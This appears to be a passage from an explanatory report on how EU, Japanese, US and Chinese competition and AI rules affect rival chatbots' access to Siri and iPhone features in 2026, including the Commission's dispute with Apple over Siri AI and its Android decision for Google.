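The most relevant duty, Article 6(7), requires Apple to let other companies use, free of charge, the same iOS features that its own services use. Apple therefore couldn't charge chatbot makers for this access in the EU, though its commission on subscriptions is a separate matter. Apple may take steps to protect the system's integrity if they are "strictly necessary and proportionate" and it can justify them.

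The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its yearly worldwide revenue, or 20% for repeated violations. Apple's revenue was about $416 billion in its 2025 financial year, so the 10% limit would be about $42 billion. The Commission fined Apple once under the DMA in 2025, for €500 million over App Store rules.

Virtual assistants are among the ten kinds of service the DMA can regulate, but the Commission had not designated any, including Siri, by September 14, 2026, Constantin reported. This doesn't exempt Siri AI, because it relies on features of iOS, which the Commission has designated.

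Designating Siri would still add to Apple's obligations. Under Article 6(3), Apple would have to show people a list of assistants to choose from when they first used Siri, as it already does for browsers. Article 6(7) would also extend to features that Siri controls, which is the closest the DMA comes to a right to plug into Siri. In March 2026, European commercial broadcasters asked the Commission to designate smart TV systems and assistants, including Siri, without applying the usual thresholds for user numbers, as it had done with iPadOS.

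Constantin argues that Europe already had a rule for xAI's complaint that Apple favored ChatGPT. Europe does have this kind of rule, but the one that applies today, Article 6(7), doesn't fit the complaint well. It compares outside companies with Apple's own services, and ChatGPT isn't one of those, so it doesn't obviously require Apple to give Grok or Claude the place in Siri that OpenAI got.

### Why Apple withheld Siri AI in the EU

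Apple argued in June that European regulators had an "extreme interpretation" of the DMA. It said that as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU, it would have to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. An assistant could then read and send messages, open files and make purchases without the user's "ongoing visibility and control".

Apple's proposed answer was the Trusted System Agent, software that would sit between a rival assistant and the iPhone. Rivals would use it to reach the same features as Siri AI. If someone asked Gemini to text their sister, for example, Gemini would presumably pass the task to the agent, which would have the message sent. Apple's announcement doesn't explain how the agent would decide what to allow, or whether it would make rival assistants slower or less capable than Siri AI.

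Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the agent gradually over 18 months, but the Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have "an equal chance to be chosen by iPhone users" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). The Commission's Q&A adds that such a delay could have entrenched Apple's position in a new market, which the DMA is meant to prevent.

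Both sides describe a period of about 18 months in which Siri AI would have been ahead of its rivals, which Apple calls a gradual rollout and the Commission calls an exemption. They differ more on whether Apple offered a real solution. Neowin's *EU Commission explains why Siri AI isn't launching in the EU* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson who wrote that Apple "did not develop proposals for DMA compliant interoperability solutions". Apple could still have proposed something that the Commission considered inadequate, but outsiders can't judge that without seeing the proposal.

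Apple probably understates how much protection users would have. The Commission says access would depend on the user's consent, and the DMA allows proportionate safeguards. Apple (2025) responded to the Commission's review of the DMA by recommending its repeal, or at least moving enforcement to an independent agency. The Commission finished the review in April 2026 and saw no need to amend the law, which it found "well-suited" to the rise of AI.

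Regnier's claim that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" stops Apple from introducing products is accurate but a little misleading. The DMA doesn't ban Siri AI, but on the Commission's reading, Apple would have broken the law by launching it on the schedule it proposed. Apple also has to work out which safeguards count as proportionate, and risks a fine if it gets this wrong.

Siri AI is available in the EU on the Mac and on Apple's Vision Pro headset. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) explains that the DMA's gatekeeper rules don't cover those devices' operating systems. Siri AI isn't available on the Apple Watch in the EU because the watch must be paired with an iPhone that has it. Developers in the EU also can't test Siri AI features for their iPhone apps, so European apps may be slower to support it even if the dispute ends.

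On June 30, Tim Cook discussed the matter by video with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Siri AI remained blocked on EU iPhones afterward. Lefebvre found in mid-August that Apple still had no clear timetable. The Commission says it will keep discussing a compliant solution with Apple, but neither side has announced one.

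### What the EU has ordered Google to do

The Commission has already spelled out what Article 6(7) means for AI assistants on Android. On July 16, 2026, it ordered Google to open 11 Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, uses. The decision doesn't bind Apple, but it is the best guide to what the Commission might ask for on the iPhone. The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts the features into four groups:

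- **Invocation:** users can start a rival assistant with the home button or a spoken phrase, even when the screen is off.
- **Context:** with consent, the assistant can use what is on the screen, data from the phone's sensors, and information that apps have chosen to share.
- **Actions:** it can send messages, change settings and work through tasks in other apps, such as ordering food.
- **Resources:** it can use the AI models already on the phone, or run its own under the same conditions as Google's.

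Extensions would provide very little of this. Even Inference Providing would leave Siri as the assistant that people start and talk to.

The Android decision gives some support to both sides of the Siri dispute. For five sensitive features, including access to app data and the ability to operate other apps, Google may limit access to assistants that meet privacy and security standards. Google and independent organizations will certify the assistants, and each assessment must take no more than four weeks. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) describes this as a marked shift toward flexibility since the April draft that gives Google back some discretion. So the Commission accepts some vetting of rival assistants, and Apple might get approval for something like the Trusted System Agent if rivals could use it from the start.

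The deadlines help Apple's case more. Google has until August 1, 2027 to open most of the features, and another year to let several assistants listen for their own phrases at once. Gemini will keep much of its advantage in the meantime, so Apple could fairly ask why it couldn't have 18 months. One answer is that Google must change a system people already use, whereas Apple wanted advance approval for a new head start. That distinction is legally reasonable, but a company such as Anthropic has to wait either way.

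It is too early to know whether forcing companies to give rivals access will work. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, called the draft Android rules "substantive and well-targeted" and argued that they could curb Google's advantage. But Android users won't see the changes until summer 2027.

The Commission could use the same procedure to specify what Apple must do for assistants. The Commission reached the Google decision in less than six months and has already used the procedure to make iPhones work better with other companies' headphones and smartwatches.

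### Japan's side button

Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act took full effect on December 18, 2025. It applies to Apple and Google, and covers smartphone operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. It requires Apple to allow other app stores and payment methods, and to offer people a choice of browser and search engine. Apple must also let other companies' apps use iOS features as effectively as its own apps do, unless it can justify a restriction on grounds such as security, privacy or child protection.

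In iOS 26.2, Apple responded in part by letting iPhone users in Japan set the side button, which normally starts Siri when held down, to open another company's voice assistant. The assistant's developer has to add support for this to its app.

This makes a rival assistant quicker to reach, but the button only opens the app. The chatbot still can't search the user's messages as Siri AI can. Many iPhones elsewhere offer a similar shortcut through the Action button, although users there can't replace Siri on the side button.

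Apple has not withheld Siri AI in Japan, and iOS 27.2 added support for Japanese in October. Japan's law also calls for equal access to iOS features, so that duty alone doesn't keep Siri AI out of a country. The difference may lie in how regulators apply it. In the EU, the Commission insisted on access for rivals from the start. Japan's law allows restrictions for reasons that include privacy and security, which may have given Apple more confidence that it could launch before giving rivals access.

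### What US courts have decided

The United States has no equivalent of the DMA, so Apple can generally choose which chatbots work in Siri. The main limit on a Gemini deal applies to Google and comes from the government's antitrust case over the company's search business.

In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute its search engine, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. He still allowed Google to pay for placement. That December, he limited its contracts for default positions, including those for generative AI products, to one year. Google and the Justice Department both appealed in early 2026.

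Under these rules, Google could pay Apple to put Gemini in Siri but couldn't require Apple to keep Claude or ChatGPT out. If it bought a default position, it would have to negotiate again every year, which would give competitors a regular chance to bid. Nothing in the ruling obliges Apple to accept Gemini, and it doesn't stop Apple from making an exclusive deal with some other company. (General antitrust law might, as Musk's companies argued in their suit over ChatGPT.)

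Apple's agreement to build Siri AI on Google's technology doesn't put the Gemini app on anyone's iPhone, so the ban on exclusive distribution probably has little bearing on it. However, the court's definition of AI products is broad enough to leave some doubt.

The Justice Department sued Apple in New Jersey in March 2024, accusing it of protecting an illegal smartphone monopoly by limiting what other companies can do on the iPhone. Its five main examples are "super apps" that combine many services, cloud gaming, messaging, smartwatches and digital wallets. The case doesn't directly concern Siri. In June 2025, a judge refused to dismiss it.

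The argument about restricted iPhone features could easily apply to assistants too. If the government wins, the court might order Apple to open those features, and chatbot makers could benefit if the order is worded broadly enough. But any order may be years away, so it doesn't help companies such as Anthropic now.

### Mainland China and Alibaba's Qwen

Mainland China's restrictions on foreign AI technology limit which providers Apple can choose. Apple had to work with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu to launch Apple Intelligence there, according to *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026). Apple got initial clearance in July and later received permits to add two Alibaba models, Qwen and Tongyi Wanxiang, to its iPhones.

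The first test version of iOS 27.3 brought some of these features to developers in China in early November. Siri can now pass certain requests to Qwen, and users can ask it about photos, PDFs and presentations, according to 凤凰网's *iOS 27.3测试版上线* (2026). Qwen can also write original text in Writing Tools and works with visual intelligence. ChatGPT does much the same things elsewhere.

Qwen is therefore the first chatbot other than ChatGPT that Apple has publicly connected to Siri in this way, though so far only in test software. Apple arranged the link with one partner in one country, so it isn't an example of Extensions. It does show that Apple can put another company's model in ChatGPT's role when it has a strong enough reason, and access to the Chinese market is an unusually strong one.

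The update leaves out Siri AI, the new Siri app and Image Playground. People in China will get the earlier version of Apple Intelligence, two years after it reached the United States. Apple released a third beta on December 1 and plans to release the final version this month, according to 新浪网's *苹果iOS 27.3 Beta 3发布！正式版本月登场 果粉心心念念的国行AI马上来* (2026).

### What iPhone users can do in each place

The table covers software that Apple had released to the public by early December 2026, on iPhones that support Apple Intelligence.

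| | Siri AI on the iPhone | Chatbots Siri can pass requests to | What the rules add |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European Union | No, only on the Mac and Vision Pro | ChatGPT, through the earlier Siri | A legal claim to the iOS features Siri uses, which rivals can't yet use in full |
| Japan | Yes | ChatGPT | The side button can open another voice assistant |
| United States | Yes | ChatGPT | Google can't make exclusive deals for the Gemini app |
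| Mainland China | No | None until iOS 27.3 comes out, then Qwen | Apple needs government approval for the AI models it uses |

An iPhone user in the United States who wants help with a rental contract can ask Siri AI or have Siri send the contract to ChatGPT. The same iPhone in France has only the earlier Siri, which can still send the contract to ChatGPT. Users in both countries have to open the Claude app to use Claude, but a law that applies in France could one day let Claude do everything Siri AI does.
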